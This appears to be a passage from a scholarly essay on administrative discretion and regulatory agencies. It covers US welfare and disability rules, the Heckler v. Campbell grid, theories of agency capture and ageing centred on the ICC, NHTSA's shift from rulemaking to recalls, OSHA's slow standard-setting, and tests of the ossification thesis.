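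*Goldberg* made terminating benefits much more like a court case. It also gave states a reason to prefer rules that depend on easily proven facts. An agency can show at a hearing that a document is missing from a file, but it would have more trouble proving that a home is unsuitable. This incentive can't have been the main cause of the shift to simpler rules, though, because states also had administrative reasons for adopting them.

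By the early 1980s the rules were very specific. A family could keep a car worth less than $1,500, rather than one it "needed". The deduction for work expenses was $75 a month, rather than whatever was "reasonably attributable" to a job. Most states also merged the separate allowances for items such as diets and laundry into one grant that varied mainly with family size. These changes protected families from a hostile caseworker's judgement but also stopped a sympathetic one from helping a family with unusual costs.

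Simon describes a form for working out monthly earnings that shows how far this went. The worker adds up the last three weekly pay stubs, divides by 3 and multiplies by 4.3, the approximate number of weeks in a month. Suppose a mother earns $100 a week but works only three weeks a month. Her real monthly earnings are $300. On the form they are

(100 + 100 + 100) / 3 × 4.3 = $430.

Her grant is therefore $130 a month too low before any allowances. When a claimant with this work pattern complained, the worker saw that the result defeated the purpose of the regulation, but he had lost the discretion to correct it and thought he had to follow the handbook.

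Workers also stopped investigating and started collecting documents. In 1969 the federal welfare department was still proposing that states accept an applicant's own statements unless there was a particular reason for doubt. A decade later, Massachusetts gave applicants a list of thirty documents it might ask for. A typical applicant needed about half of them, and had to deal with five or six other offices to get them. One of the mothers Simon met in Boston had to prove that her four children were at school. She had already supplied letters from all four schools three times in six months, but in August one school's office was closed. When she brought in the last letter, her worker said it was too late, and her payments stopped. The worker did not tell her that she could be reinstated at once by applying to another unit of the same office.

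As a lawyer, Simon met the people the system had failed, so his cases can't show how common such failures were. Mechanical rules also sometimes helped recipients. For a few months in 1980, Boston welfare workers believed that when a recipient's pay rose, they could not reduce the grant until the recipient had brought in three successive pay stubs.

The strongest pressure for paperwork came from managers and Congress. Under Quality Control, federal officials checked a sample of each state's cases and estimated the share of payments that were wrong. From 1973 a state with too many errors risked losing federal money. The share of cases with errors fell from 41 per cent that year to 25 per cent by 1976, but one study attributed a third of the fall to the simpler rules, which gave workers and reviewers less to disagree about. Another study attributed half of the decline in overpayments between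 1975 and 1977 to reviewers having more cases and so less time to find mistakes in each.

Massachusetts had an error rate of 14.9 per cent of payments in 1979 and faced a penalty of nearly $5 million. About 41 per cent of that rate, or 6 percentage points, came from missing proof that recipients had applied for Social Security numbers or registered for a work programme. Many of the people without numbers were children below school age, who were unlikely to have unreported wages. The state pulled every file and threatened to cut off recipients whose papers were missing. This was an easy way to reduce the official error rate, and it required no judgement about whether a family was poor.

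American public assistance therefore ended up with formal hearings for families about to lose their benefits and clerical processing for everyone else. A hearing could correct a worker's misreading of the rules, but it offered less protection against a rule applied as written.

### A hotel maid's claim on the grid

Social Security disability insurance pays workers who can no longer do any substantial job. The law professor Jerry Mashaw studied this programme in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) and distinguished three models of what makes an official decision just. Under bureaucratic rationality, officials collect facts and apply rules to carry out the legislature's programme accurately and at reasonable cost. Under professional treatment, a doctor or social worker uses clinical judgement to find what would help the client. Under moral judgement, an independent decision-maker hears the people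 involved and decides what they deserve, much as a trial judge does. Mashaw thought the disability programme mostly followed bureaucratic rationality. He largely defended that model and looked for ways to improve it from inside the agency.

The same claim raises a different question under each model. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 83-46c* (1983) summarizes the claim of Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure. A professional might have asked whether treatment or retraining could get her back to work, and a judge whether it was fair to expect a woman of her age and history to start again. The agency asked whether she could do any job that existed in significant numbers in the national economy.

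The agency reached that question in five steps. Officials check whether the claimant is working, whether she has a severe impairment, and whether her condition is on a list of those that qualify automatically. If it isn't, they ask whether she can still do her old job and, if not, whether she can do another. An administrative law judge, who holds hearings for the agency, found that Campbell could not go back to hotel work but could do "light work", which involves lifting up to 20 pounds and usually a good deal of standing or walking.

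The last step used to depend on vocational experts, who testified about the jobs a claimant could do, and similar people could get different results. In 1978 the agency published the medical-vocational guidelines, or "grid", to make decisions faster and more consistent. The grid combines a claimant's physical capacity with her age, education and work experience. Campbell had a limited education and had done only unskilled work. For someone with that background who could communicate in English, it gave these results:

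| Most demanding work the claimant can do | Aged 52 | Aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | Disabled | Disabled |
| Light | Not disabled | Disabled |
| Medium | Not disabled | Not disabled |

Campbell was ruled "not disabled" at 52, but she would have qualified with the same back condition three years later, or at 52 if the judge had found that she could manage only sedentary work. The grid at that time also counted a 52-year-old with her capacity and work history as disabled if she could not communicate in English. Campbell, who was born in Panama, had trouble speaking and writing English but could read and understand it fairly well. The judge still had discretion in deciding which row and column of the grid described her, but almost none after that.

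The grid had some exceptions. Officials were not supposed to apply the age limits mechanically to someone close to a boundary, or to decide a claim from the tables alone if the claimant's main problem was something other than limited strength, such as a mental illness.

A federal appeals court sided with Campbell and required the agency to name specific jobs that she could do. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The majority accepted that the law promised claimants individual hearings, but held that the agency could settle some kinds of issue by general rule. The agency had to decide individually what Campbell could do, but not whether jobs existed for people like her. The Court added that if the agency had tested such facts fairly while making the rule, the rulemaking gave claimants enough protection. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented in part because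 he thought the judge at Campbell's hearing had not asked enough about her actual abilities.

In the disability programme, managers pressed for the rule, and a claimant, Campbell, resisted it because she wanted her case decided on evidence about herself. AFDC claimants' lawyers had wanted fixed standards to protect their clients from individual judgements. Lawyers for the poor took opposite sides because their clients faced different dangers. AFDC workers had often judged a mother's morals, while vocational experts made judgements about jobs.

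State officials first decided most disability claims from medical papers, and a claimant who lost could ask for a court-like hearing before an administrative law judge. In 1976 the Supreme Court declined to extend *Goldberg* to disability benefits, so the agency could stop payments before holding a hearing. The Court reasoned partly that written medical reports were a sounder basis for a decision than the disputed facts in many welfare cases. After the grid, claimants had one fewer issue to argue at a hearing.

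The agency's internal instructions, which ranked below the grid, could be harsher still. Simon notes that the agency also rewrote these instructions to make judgements simpler and more mechanical. The agency acknowledged that the new instructions often required officials to deny claims they could have allowed by considering the purpose of the statute. Few claimants would have seen the instructions before applying.

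### Was the lost discretion worth keeping?

In the 1960s, Yale law professor Charles Reich gave claimants' lawyers their main argument for rules. Reich wanted benefits to have legal protection similar to that of property, because an official who can withhold a family's income can also control how the family lives. The Supreme Court cited him in *Goldberg*, and *Charles Reich’s Unruly Administrative State (2020)* credits him with a crucial part in creating the law that governs an individual's encounters with the state.

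The history of AFDC supports Reich's warning about discretion. Officials used their broad discretion to conduct night raids and judge mothers' homes, and the families needed the money too much to refuse. Britain's secret code and its officers' feelings about the unemployed also support him, though they show unequal treatment more than control. Rules solved less of the problem than he hoped. The Boston mother did not face questions about her private life, but she still lost her income because one official was unhelpful. Reich's argument fits disability insurance least well, because the grid replaced inconsistent testimony about jobs, not an official's power over the claimant's conduct.

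Richard Titmuss, a scholar of social policy and vice-chairman of the Supplementary Benefits Commission, answered the claimants' lawyers in 1971. He attacked what he called the "pathology of legalism", a system so full of rules and precedents that it could no longer respond to individual need. He also expected litigation to spread. He still wanted people to have precise, even inflexible, legal rights to most of their income, with some discretion to meet needs that no rule had foreseen.

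The American form for monthly earnings is close to the rigidity Titmuss feared, and so is a grid under which the same back injury counts as disabling at 55 but not at 52. His prediction about litigation was less accurate. At least 45 per cent of British supplementary benefit appeals in 1978 concerned discretionary payments, so discretion was already causing many disputes before the regulations. Welfare rights groups were encouraging appeals in those years, which makes it hard to say how many disputes either system would have produced without them. Titmuss was more accurate about lawyers, who gained a much larger role in British tribunals once there were detailed regulations to interpret.

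Bradshaw's further objection to legal rights is that a legislature can take back what a court awards. He reports that some American states complied with Supreme Court rulings on welfare by reducing everyone's benefits. The *Simper* claimants lost the legal basis for their claims in a similar way. But discretionary benefits were no safer from a government that wanted to save money, as the Social Fund's fixed budgets later showed.

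Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, thought officials needed discretion but usually had too much of it. He guessed that perhaps nine-tenths of the injustice in the legal system came from discretion and only a tenth from rules. He offered no count to support this estimate, and Simon's cases suggest that the share from rules could grow as rules replaced discretion. Davis advised confining discretion with clearer statutes, structuring it with published rules, and checking it through fair tribunals and courts.

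The disability grid follows that advice fairly closely. The agency published it, left the judge to assess each claimant's abilities and allowed appeals. The British Commission had structured its officers' discretion with rules, but it kept the rules secret and didn't make sure officers used them. The 1980 regulations came closer to Davis's plan. When an MP asked for local officers to get their discretion back, Chalker replied (Hansard, 1981) that officers could still make some payments where the "very tightly drawn rules" might harm a claimant. AFDC went further than Davis wanted, since the worker with the pay stubs believed he couldn't depart from the form.

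Philippe Nonet returned to the problem nine years after his study of California's accident commission, in *Law and Society in Transition* (1978), written with the sociologist Philip Selznick. The book describes three kinds of law. Repressive law serves the people in power. Autonomous law restrains them with independent courts, fixed rules and strict procedure. Responsive law keeps those restraints but lets officials adapt a rule when it defeats its purpose. Nonet and Selznick knew that this freedom could bring back arbitrary power, so they wanted officials to justify their choices by the programme's purposes and remain open to criticism.

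The midnight raids look like repressive law and the documentation rules like a poor version of autonomous law. A responsive worker would have noticed that the mother with the pay stubs earned $300 a month and used that figure, because the form was meant to estimate her monthly earnings. Simon similarly proposed that skilled workers in decentralized offices apply less formal rules, and he argued that the social workers who founded the programme had never had a fair chance to try this.

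Handler explains that individual treatment is difficult because it needs staff with the time and the will to investigate, and large welfare offices had overworked, poorly trained staff who soon left. The British inspectors also found that officers who thought they were meeting genuine needs favoured the kinds of people they liked. Responsive law would need some way to detect this favouritism, and reviewing individual files might not be enough, because the inspectors found few individual decisions they would have changed.

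Some of the lost discretion would have been much easier to keep. An official deciding whether a family needs a washing machine has to compare that family with others and make a judgement that a colleague might not share. But he can confirm that a woman works only three weeks a month, and so does not earn 4.3 weeks' wages, just by asking her employer. An agency could keep fixed rules for needs such as washing machines and still let officials correct factual errors like this one if they give a written reason.

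## Do regulatory agencies decline simply because they age?

An agency can also become passive for a reason unconnected with rules or precedents. The people who campaigned for it may lose interest, so that its officials deal mainly with the industry they regulate. Marver Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, built a theory of ageing on this idea in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He argued that federal commissions tend to pass through four stages:

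| Stage | Political support | Procedure | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestation | Reformers campaign, sometimes for decades, and win a compromise statute | None yet | None yet |
| Youth | Supporters think they have won and drift away, while the industry stays organized | The industry tests the new powers in court | Staff are eager but inexperienced |
| Maturity | Few people outside the industry pay attention | Staff rely on precedent and routine, and cases back up | The commission manages the industry more than it polices it |
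| Old age | The industry is the commission's main defender, and Congress is reluctant to give it money | Routine matters more than results | The commission is mostly passive and protects existing firms |

Bernstein allowed the stages to vary in length, and thought a scandal or an emergency might end a commission's old age.

The theory depends on who keeps showing up at the commission. Suppose a railroad charges a cent a bushel too much for carrying wheat. A farmer who ships 2,000 bushels a year loses $20, which won't pay for a trip to Washington. A railroad that carries 20 million bushels gains $200,000, enough to pay several lawyers to represent it before the commission. Thousands of angry farmers may still turn out during a campaign for regulation. Afterwards they go home, many believing the new commission will look after them, while the lawyers stay. The commissioners then get most of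 their information, criticism and offers of help from the railroad's side.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The usual example is the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways. According to American Heritage's *The Controversial World Of The Regulatory Agencies*, this was nearly twenty years after the first bill for federal regulation, which fits the long gestation Bernstein describes.

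Three years before Bernstein's book, Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), named for a wasting disease, traced the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Farmers and commercial shippers had won the statute that created it, but the railroads and the courts held the Commission back for two decades. In 1906 Congress gave it power to set maximum rates. When the railroads first asked for a general increase, in 1911, the Commission refused and set strict criteria for later requests. Until 1918 it rejected such requests or granted only a small part of them.

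After the First World War, the old supporters of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) mattered less. The Commission had ended the worst abuses, so shippers relaxed, and farmers lost political influence as the country urbanized. The Commission turned to the railroads for support, and they defended it loyally. In 1950 President Truman proposed giving more power to the chairmen of several commissions. After hearings dominated by railroad witnesses and their allies, a Senate committee recommended blocking the plan for the ICC but not three nearly identical plans for other commissions. The full Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13.

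Huntington thought the Commission made favourable decisions in return for this support, and he compared freight rates with wholesale prices to show it. Both indexes start at 100 in 1913.

| | Freight rates | Wholesale prices | Freight rates relative to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–29 | About 165 | About 140 | 18% higher |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 | 15% higher |
| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 | 4% higher |
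| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 | 1% lower |

Huntington called the gap between 1924 and 1945 a "graphic measure of the price of railroad support". It is a rough measure. A 1920 statute required the Commission to set rates that gave the railroads as a whole a fair return, so some of the change came from Congress. The Commission also tried at least once to help farmers, ordering a rate cut for California growers after Congress passed a resolution in farmers' favour in 1925. The Supreme Court reversed the order because the resolution had not changed the law. By 1950 the gap had disappeared, although Huntington believed that the Commission was as dependent on the railroads as ever. He cited instead how quickly it had raised rates after the war, since regulated prices usually lag well behind inflation.

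His evidence on trucks is stronger. In 1932 the Commission acknowledged that shippers were not asking for protection from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges for their competitors. The Commission endorsed regulation anyway and campaigned for it until Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935. A commission that seeks new powers over an entire industry is hardly passive, even if it acts for the railroads. Capture and passivity are therefore separate changes, though Bernstein put them in the same stage.

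The dates also fit the ageing theory poorly. The ICC was toughest on the railroads when it was between 19 and about 30 years old, after a weak start. Huntington himself thought an agency's health depended on finding new supporters as the old ones lost power, not on its age. The ICC had done this once, after 1918, but failed to do it again when trucks and aircraft took traffic from the railroads. By then its position was weakening. The Supreme Court upheld it in about 93 per cent of cases between 1936 and 1940, but only 74 per cent between 1946 and 1950.

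Huntington wanted to put the Commission's regulatory work under the Secretary of Commerce. A critic, Williams, objected, but Huntington replied in *The ICC Re-Examined* that Williams had not defended the Commission's existence as such.

### Downs and the ageing of the staff

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs argued that organizations become more conservative as they age unless they are growing very fast or replacing many of their staff. People committed to a particular policy, whom he called "zealots", often start a new bureau. While it grows, it attracts ambitious "climbers", because growth creates senior posts. When growth slows, the best climbers leave for other jobs. Those who stay have fewer chances of promotion and more to lose from a mistake, so many become "conservers", who mainly want to keep what they have.

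The staff also age together. Suppose an agency hires 400 people with an average age of 30 in its first few years, and 4 per cent of those who remain leave each year. After twenty years about 180 are left, now around 50 and holding most of the senior posts, and younger officials have to wait for them to retire. An agency could therefore grow cautious even if its outside supporters remained loyal and the industry never influenced it. Downs also thought that older bureaus accumulate rules and routines that are hard to change, so his theory partly overlaps with the explanation based on rules and precedents.

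### How to tell the explanations apart

An agency that has lost its supporters may still have wide discretion, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did when it kept new airlines out. An agency bound by its own decisions may have loyal supporters and still be unable to do what they want. Bernstein and Downs both mixed these causes, and a real agency could suffer from all of them at once, but some observations would help to separate them:

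| Observation | If supporters have left | If past decisions bind the agency | If the staff have aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case that no precedent covers | The industry usually wins | Either side may win | Officials choose the safest result |
| A new reform movement wins political support | Initiative returns under the old rules | Little changes until someone repeals or overrules old decisions | Little changes until new staff arrive |
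| Many senior officials retire | Little changes | Little changes | Initiative returns |
| Two agencies have the same age but very different caseloads | They behave alike | The busier one has fewer open choices | They behave alike |

Cases without a precedent are more useful for judging whether officials favour the industry. Where a precedent exists, the industry could win either because officials favour it or because its lawyers chose a good test case years earlier.

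Lost support seems to explain the ICC's record on rates better than binding precedent does. The Commission set strict criteria in 1911 but later granted a long series of rate increases anyway. But the 1920 statute changed what the Commission had to consider, so this comparison is also imperfect.

### Testing the theory

Six years after his book, Bernstein admitted in *The Regulatory Process* that the claim that industries capture their regulators had gained credence "partly by repetition", and that researchers had rarely published detailed studies of it. He was by then directing a comparison of seven federal programmes, which differed in ways that a common life cycle would not explain. For example, two bureaus of the Interior Department jointly ran mineral leasing on public land, but one was formal and centralised, while the other was informal and left more to its field offices.

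Meier and Plumlee carried out the most direct test in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (1978). They followed eight regulatory agencies over their entire lives and examined political support, relations with the regulated interests, and rigidity. The older agencies had not necessarily lost support, become more captured, or grown more rigid.

Eight agencies are enough to refute the claim that every agency declines with age, but not to rule out a weaker tendency. Older agencies have more precedents, but whether the result on rigidity counts against the explanation from precedents depends on when those precedents appeared. If precedents settle most questions within a couple of years, as in the illustrative model, a researcher who compared an agency at 20 and at 40 would find almost no change, even though precedents had bound it tightly the whole time. The number of contested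 decisions in the first few years would be a better measure of the effect of precedents than age.

The effects of an agency's age are also easy to confuse with the effects of the period. American Heritage describes a movement to guarantee fair procedure, which led to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and helped put lawyers in charge of much regulation. The Act's standard procedures applied to both the ICC, which was then 59 years old, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was 12. Someone who studied only the ICC might mistake the greater formality of those years for an effect of its age.

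Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, raised a similar problem about capture. The economist George Stigler had found that the ICC protected existing carriers from truckers in the 1920s and 1930s, and concluded that regulation exists to benefit producers. Weingast pointed out that Bernstein's theory predicts the same behaviour from a commission of that age. Determining whether an industry designed an agency or took it over later requires looking at the agency's whole history. The ICC's refusals before 1918 suggest that the industry took it over later.

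Weingast proposed a third possibility, which he called political cycles. Legislators serve consumers or other large, unorganized groups as long as those people vote on the issue. When they stop, the agency's policy shifts towards the industry, but it can shift back if a new movement appears. In this model the agency responds to voters through the legislature, and its age has no effect of its own.

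Weingast tested the three theories on the budgets of agencies regulating consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. He reasoned that an agency spends more when it serves an unorganized public than when it serves an organized industry, so Congress's appropriations should show whom it wants the agency to serve. This is plausible, since an industry can supply its own data and report its own rule-breakers. His model fit best in every field except food and drugs, where none of the theories worked.

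He described these results as preliminary. The budget figures for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covered thirteen fiscal years, but those for the Consumer Product Safety Commission covered only three, too few to show a cycle. A budget can also rise because of inflation or a heavier workload. The results are better evidence that Congress sometimes funded the protection of unorganized groups than that agencies go through a regular cycle.

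Sabatier's *Regulatory Policy-Making* (1977) criticized the case studies behind much of the argument. Many were written to expose an agency's failings and oversimplified what influenced it, and most covered only a few decisions. One of his examples was *Vanishing Air* (1970), a study of federal pollution policy by a task force of mostly law students. It attacked officials for being timid without acknowledging that almost nobody was then pressing them to do more. Other research found that officials at the National Air Pollution Control Administration were willing to be aggressive once they had worked to build support. An agency that lacks supporters can therefore work to gain them, as California's accident board did when it published its injury figures.

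Sabatier also suggested a scale for comparing agencies, from those that let an industry regulate itself to those that regulate it aggressively. One component was initiative, which ranged from relying only on case-by-case decisions to writing rules on controversial subjects without prompting. Others included how strict the rules were, how freely officials granted exceptions and how readily they went to court. He suspected that these components usually varied together but left the question to later research. The ICC's campaign to regulate trucks is an exception, since the agency showed a great deal of initiative in pursuing a policy the railroads wanted.

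In *Television's Guardians*, a history of the broadcasting regulator, Baughman (1985) made a complaint like Sabatier's. He thought too many scholars had set out to confirm a "commonplace theory" of capture.

### The early years

Bernstein's theory is mostly about decline, but an agency's first years may matter more. *After "the regulatory moment" in comparative regulatory studies* (2013) focuses on the early stages of his life cycle, when the structure of a regulatory regime takes shape. It proposes a more detailed model of those stages and applies it to several sectors in the United States and Britain.

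This focus makes it easier to see when an agency has not declined. A study that began in 1950 could easily have described many state compensation agencies as old and worn out, when they had been passive from the start.

The part of Bernstein's theory that survives is his claim that an agency needs supporters who keep paying attention after it opens. Their attention often fades with time, but it can last for decades or disappear within a few years. He may also be right, for some agencies, that precedent and routine take over in maturity, although age is a poor guide to when that happens.

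### Agencies that recovered

The ICC recovered its power in 1906, at age 19, when a president and a coalition of farmers and shippers got it a stronger statute. The FTC, founded in 1914, revived more than once. American Heritage writes that Franklin Roosevelt's appointees "revivified" it somewhat in the 1930s. By the late 1960s it was again known for passivity, and in 1969 both the American Bar Association and a group working with consumer advocate Ralph Nader published harsh reports on it. New chairmen reorganized the staff, and in 1971 the FTC began to demand that advertisers provide evidence for their claims.

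In 1975 Congress gave the FTC express power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices, much as Landis had wished. The FTC's revival had begun before this statute, so its old decisions evidently had not been holding it back. But the recovery later weakened. In 1978 the FTC proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children, and businesses objected strongly. Two years later Congress stopped it from basing that rule on unfairness. This sequence fits Weingast's cycles better than a single decline with age.

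The Civil Aeronautics Board changed direction when it was nearly forty years old. In the late 1970s, under the economist Alfred Kahn, it began to approve discount fares and let airlines compete on more routes. It started before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, so it was using discretion it already had. In doing so, it helped bring about its own abolition.

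## When have safety regulators given up making rules for handling cases?

In the 1960s many American lawyers hoped that general rules would spare new agencies the slow casework of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the National Labor Relations Board. Kenneth Culp Davis, who wanted published rules to confine officials' discretion, called rulemaking one of the "greatest inventions of modern government". Congress acted on this hope in 1966 by voting unanimously for a federal agency to write safety rules for cars. The agency became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970, and lawyers now cite it more often than any other regulator as an example of one that gave up making rules and turned to handling cases.

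Mashaw and Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) traced how NHTSA changed from an innovator in safety into an agency that mostly reacted to defects. Contreras, in *Book Note* (1991), read their account as a series of failures caused by the agency's legal environment and internal divisions. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), Mashaw and Harfst preferred to call it a story of adaptation.

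### Rules for technology that hardly existed

The 1966 Act required the agency to write practicable standards, stated in objective terms, that met the need for safety, with cost a secondary concern. Congress wanted carmakers to develop safety equipment they would not have developed otherwise. The Act also let the agency order recalls of defective vehicles, but reformers expected little from that power because broken parts caused only a tiny share of accidents.

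By 1976 NHTSA had about 50 standards, covering almost every part of a car from the brakes to the mirrors. Some of the early ones made carmakers follow what the Society of Automotive Engineers already recommended. The most ambitious one called for passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part.

In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court rejected most of the objections to the passive-restraint rule but sent it back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely enough. Laboratories using different dummies could have got different results from the same car, so the test was not objective. NHTSA reissued the rule with new specifications about nine months later.

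The ruling did more damage by still allowing carmakers to use an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Carmakers fitted it to their 1974 models, and motorists hated it. Safety campaigners estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it that October, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same statute strengthened recalls by requiring free repairs, doubling fines and giving NHTSA the power to demand documents.

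Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases about its rules, including one over antilock brakes. Judges wanted evidence that new equipment would work on real roads. NHTSA could seldom supply it, because its rules required equipment that hardly anyone used yet, and the Act let carmakers sue before anybody had tried to comply. An industry executive reportedly said that carmakers fought even minor rules so that the agency would never get to the big ones.

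### Why recalls were easier to defend

To require stronger wheels on every new truck, NHTSA would have had to design a test, show that manufacturers could pass it and persuade a court that the roads would be safer. But if one company's wheels were already breaking, NHTSA could seek a recall by showing that more than a trivial number had broken, without explaining the cause or finding anyone who had been hurt. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, the court was willing to count failures that owners had caused by overloading their vehicles, as long as the company could have foreseen the overloading.

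Recalls also looked familiar to judges, who were making it easier in those years for consumers to sue over defective products. A recall concerned one manufacturer and a part that had already failed, whereas a rule was meant to prevent future accidents across a whole industry.

By Mashaw and Harfst's count, recalls covered about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70, 33 million in 1971–75 and 39 million in 1976–80. In some years of the late 1970s, more cars were recalled than were sold new. The recalls probably improved safety only modestly. A federal survey in 2008 traced only 130 of 5,471 accidents, or 2.4 per cent, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those vehicles were just old or badly maintained. A rule can require cars to protect drivers who make mistakes, while a recall only restores a car to what its maker had promised. However, one econometric study estimated that recalling a model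 cut its accidents by about 10 per cent.

After NHTSA turned to recalls, its staff could still open investigations on their own initiative, based on complaints or accident data, but only after something had broken.

### Did the courts cause the retreat?

Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, disputed most of this account before a Senate subcommittee. He accepted that NHTSA issued fewer rules after 1976, but other figures he collected point the other way:

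| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules a year | 49 (1967–76) | 19 (1977–86) |
| Pages of vehicle-safety regulations | 218 (1976) | 572 (2002) |
| Average cost of safety standards per car, in 2002 dollars | $268 (1968–78) | $760 (1991–2001) |
| Lives saved a year by safety equipment | 1,373 (1968–78) | 14,142 (1991–2001) |

The last two rows are weaker evidence of new rulemaking than they look. Cars built in the 1990s still had to meet the standards of the 1960s, so the later cost probably includes the cost of meeting many old rules. Seat belts also saved more lives once states made people wear them, which required no new NHTSA rule. According to the agency's cost report, the source of the third row, the cost and weight that safety standards added to passenger cars changed little between 1974 and 1986 because no major new standard took effect.

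Coglianese's best argument is that NHTSA did not cut back on rulemaking soon after it lost in court. It suffered three court defeats in 1972, yet it issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than before. The number of proposed rules fell sharply only after October 1974, when Congress banned the interlock. NHTSA's budget for operations and research had also been shrinking since 1972. And by 1974 it already had standards for most parts of a car, so we would expect fewer new ones even without a lawsuit.

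The timing suggests that Congress mattered more than the *Chrysler* ruling. But the ruling had led to cars being sold with the interlock, and the agency lost three more cases in 1974, 1976 and 1978. The courts could have discouraged rulemaking indirectly and over several years, without causing a sudden drop in 1973.

Coglianese also found that manufacturers themselves began many of the recalls counted in the totals. Defect recalls begun by NHTSA fell just after the defeats of 1972 and did not rise from the first half of the decade to the second. This weakens the claim that the agency's staff moved from rules to recalls. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the courts, because a manufacturer that expects to lose a recall case has good reason to announce the recall itself.

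The two sides also read NHTSA's record in court differently. Coglianese counted 23 court decisions on its vehicle-safety rules since 1967, and NHTSA won 14 of them completely. If his list matches the one Mashaw and Harfst used, NHTSA lost six of the first ten cases but only three of the next thirteen. Mashaw and Harfst attribute the improvement to the kind of rules NHTSA was writing. Between 1987 and 2002 it issued few important rules. When Congress then pushed it to write more, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control, so they had no reason to sue. Its only defeat after the mid-1980s came in a case brought by people who thought a rule was too weak.

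NHTSA therefore went back to making rules, but it no longer forced new technology on carmakers. A count of rules alone would not show that change.

### Limits for 428 chemicals

The 1970 Act that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed it, for two years, to adopt existing industry and federal standards without public comment. Most of its limits on workers' exposure to chemicals date from that period. After that, each new standard needed a proposal, comments and, if anyone asked for one, a public hearing. In 1980 the Supreme Court annulled OSHA's limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, and required the agency to show that a chemical posed a significant risk at existing levels before lowering the limit.

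In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule for 428 substances. It tightened 212 limits, added 164 new ones and left 52 as they were. Employers sued over limits they thought were too strict, and unions sued over limits they thought were too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. The judges said OSHA could cover many substances in one rule, but it had to show for each of them that the risk was significant and that the affected industries could meet the new limit. OSHA went back to its old limits, and most of them still applied decades later.

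Auditors who work for Congress later measured how long OSHA took to write standards. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010:

| Decade | Standards finished | Average months from start to finish | Average months from proposal to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
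| All, including one from 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

At that rate of 58 standards in thirty years, OSHA would need about 220 years to cover the 428 substances one at a time, even if it did nothing else. A quarter of the standards took ten years or more, according to *GAO Chief*, an account of a Senate hearing in the trade magazine EHS Today. The average also leaves out standards that were unfinished when the auditors reported. OSHA had been working on one for silica dust since 1997 and did not issue it until 2016.

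The delays could be dangerous. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which deals with labour law, that a federal board had urged OSHA to write a rule on explosive dust. Two years later, while OSHA was still struggling with the procedure, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers.

Officials and other experts told GAO that the causes included added procedures, changing priorities and strict judicial review. But the nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took about 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, so the deadlines alone may not explain the difference.

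OSHA meanwhile relied on inspections and on a general duty in its Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards. In 2009 it used this duty against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death. No standard covered crowds, and writing one would have taken years. Like a recall, the case let the agency act on a danger that had already become apparent.

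OSHA can also issue emergency standards without the usual delay, but it issued none between 1983 and 2021 because it found the evidence the Act requires hard to assemble. It then issued two during the covid pandemic. The broader one told large employers to require vaccination or testing, and the Supreme Court blocked it within about two months.

Inspections can also help an agency write rules. Officials at the separate agency for mines told GAO that their inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year and bring back knowledge that the agency uses in new standards. OSHA, which covers more than eight million workplaces, has to arrange special site visits to gather similar information.

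### Testing the ossification thesis

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity made the general version of this argument in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He thought courts, presidents and Congress had all made rulemaking slow and rigid since the mid-1970s. Courts demanded long explanations and a full record of evidence, the White House reviewed drafts, and Congress required more analysis. Agencies responded by writing fewer rules, taking longer over them, abandoning proposals and making policy in less formal ways. McGarity took the word "ossification" from Donald Elliott, a lawyer who had used it at a conference in 1990.

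Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions at the Department of the Interior, which manages public land, national parks and wildlife. They chose it because its main agencies had existed throughout the study period. They identified 2,792 proposed rules from 1950 to 1990, matched them with final rules and compared the years through 1975 with the years after.

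The department did not write fewer rules. Its yearly output rose by more than 50 per cent between the two periods, leaving out the early 1950s, when it rarely asked for public comments. Nor did it abandon many more proposals, since it finished about 89 per cent of them in the earlier period and 88 per cent in the later one. But it did slow down:

| Time since proposal | Share finished, up to 1975 | Share finished, 1976–90 |
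|---|---|---|
| About 200 days | 80% | 40% |
| One year | 90% | 65% |
| Two years | More than 90% | 90% |

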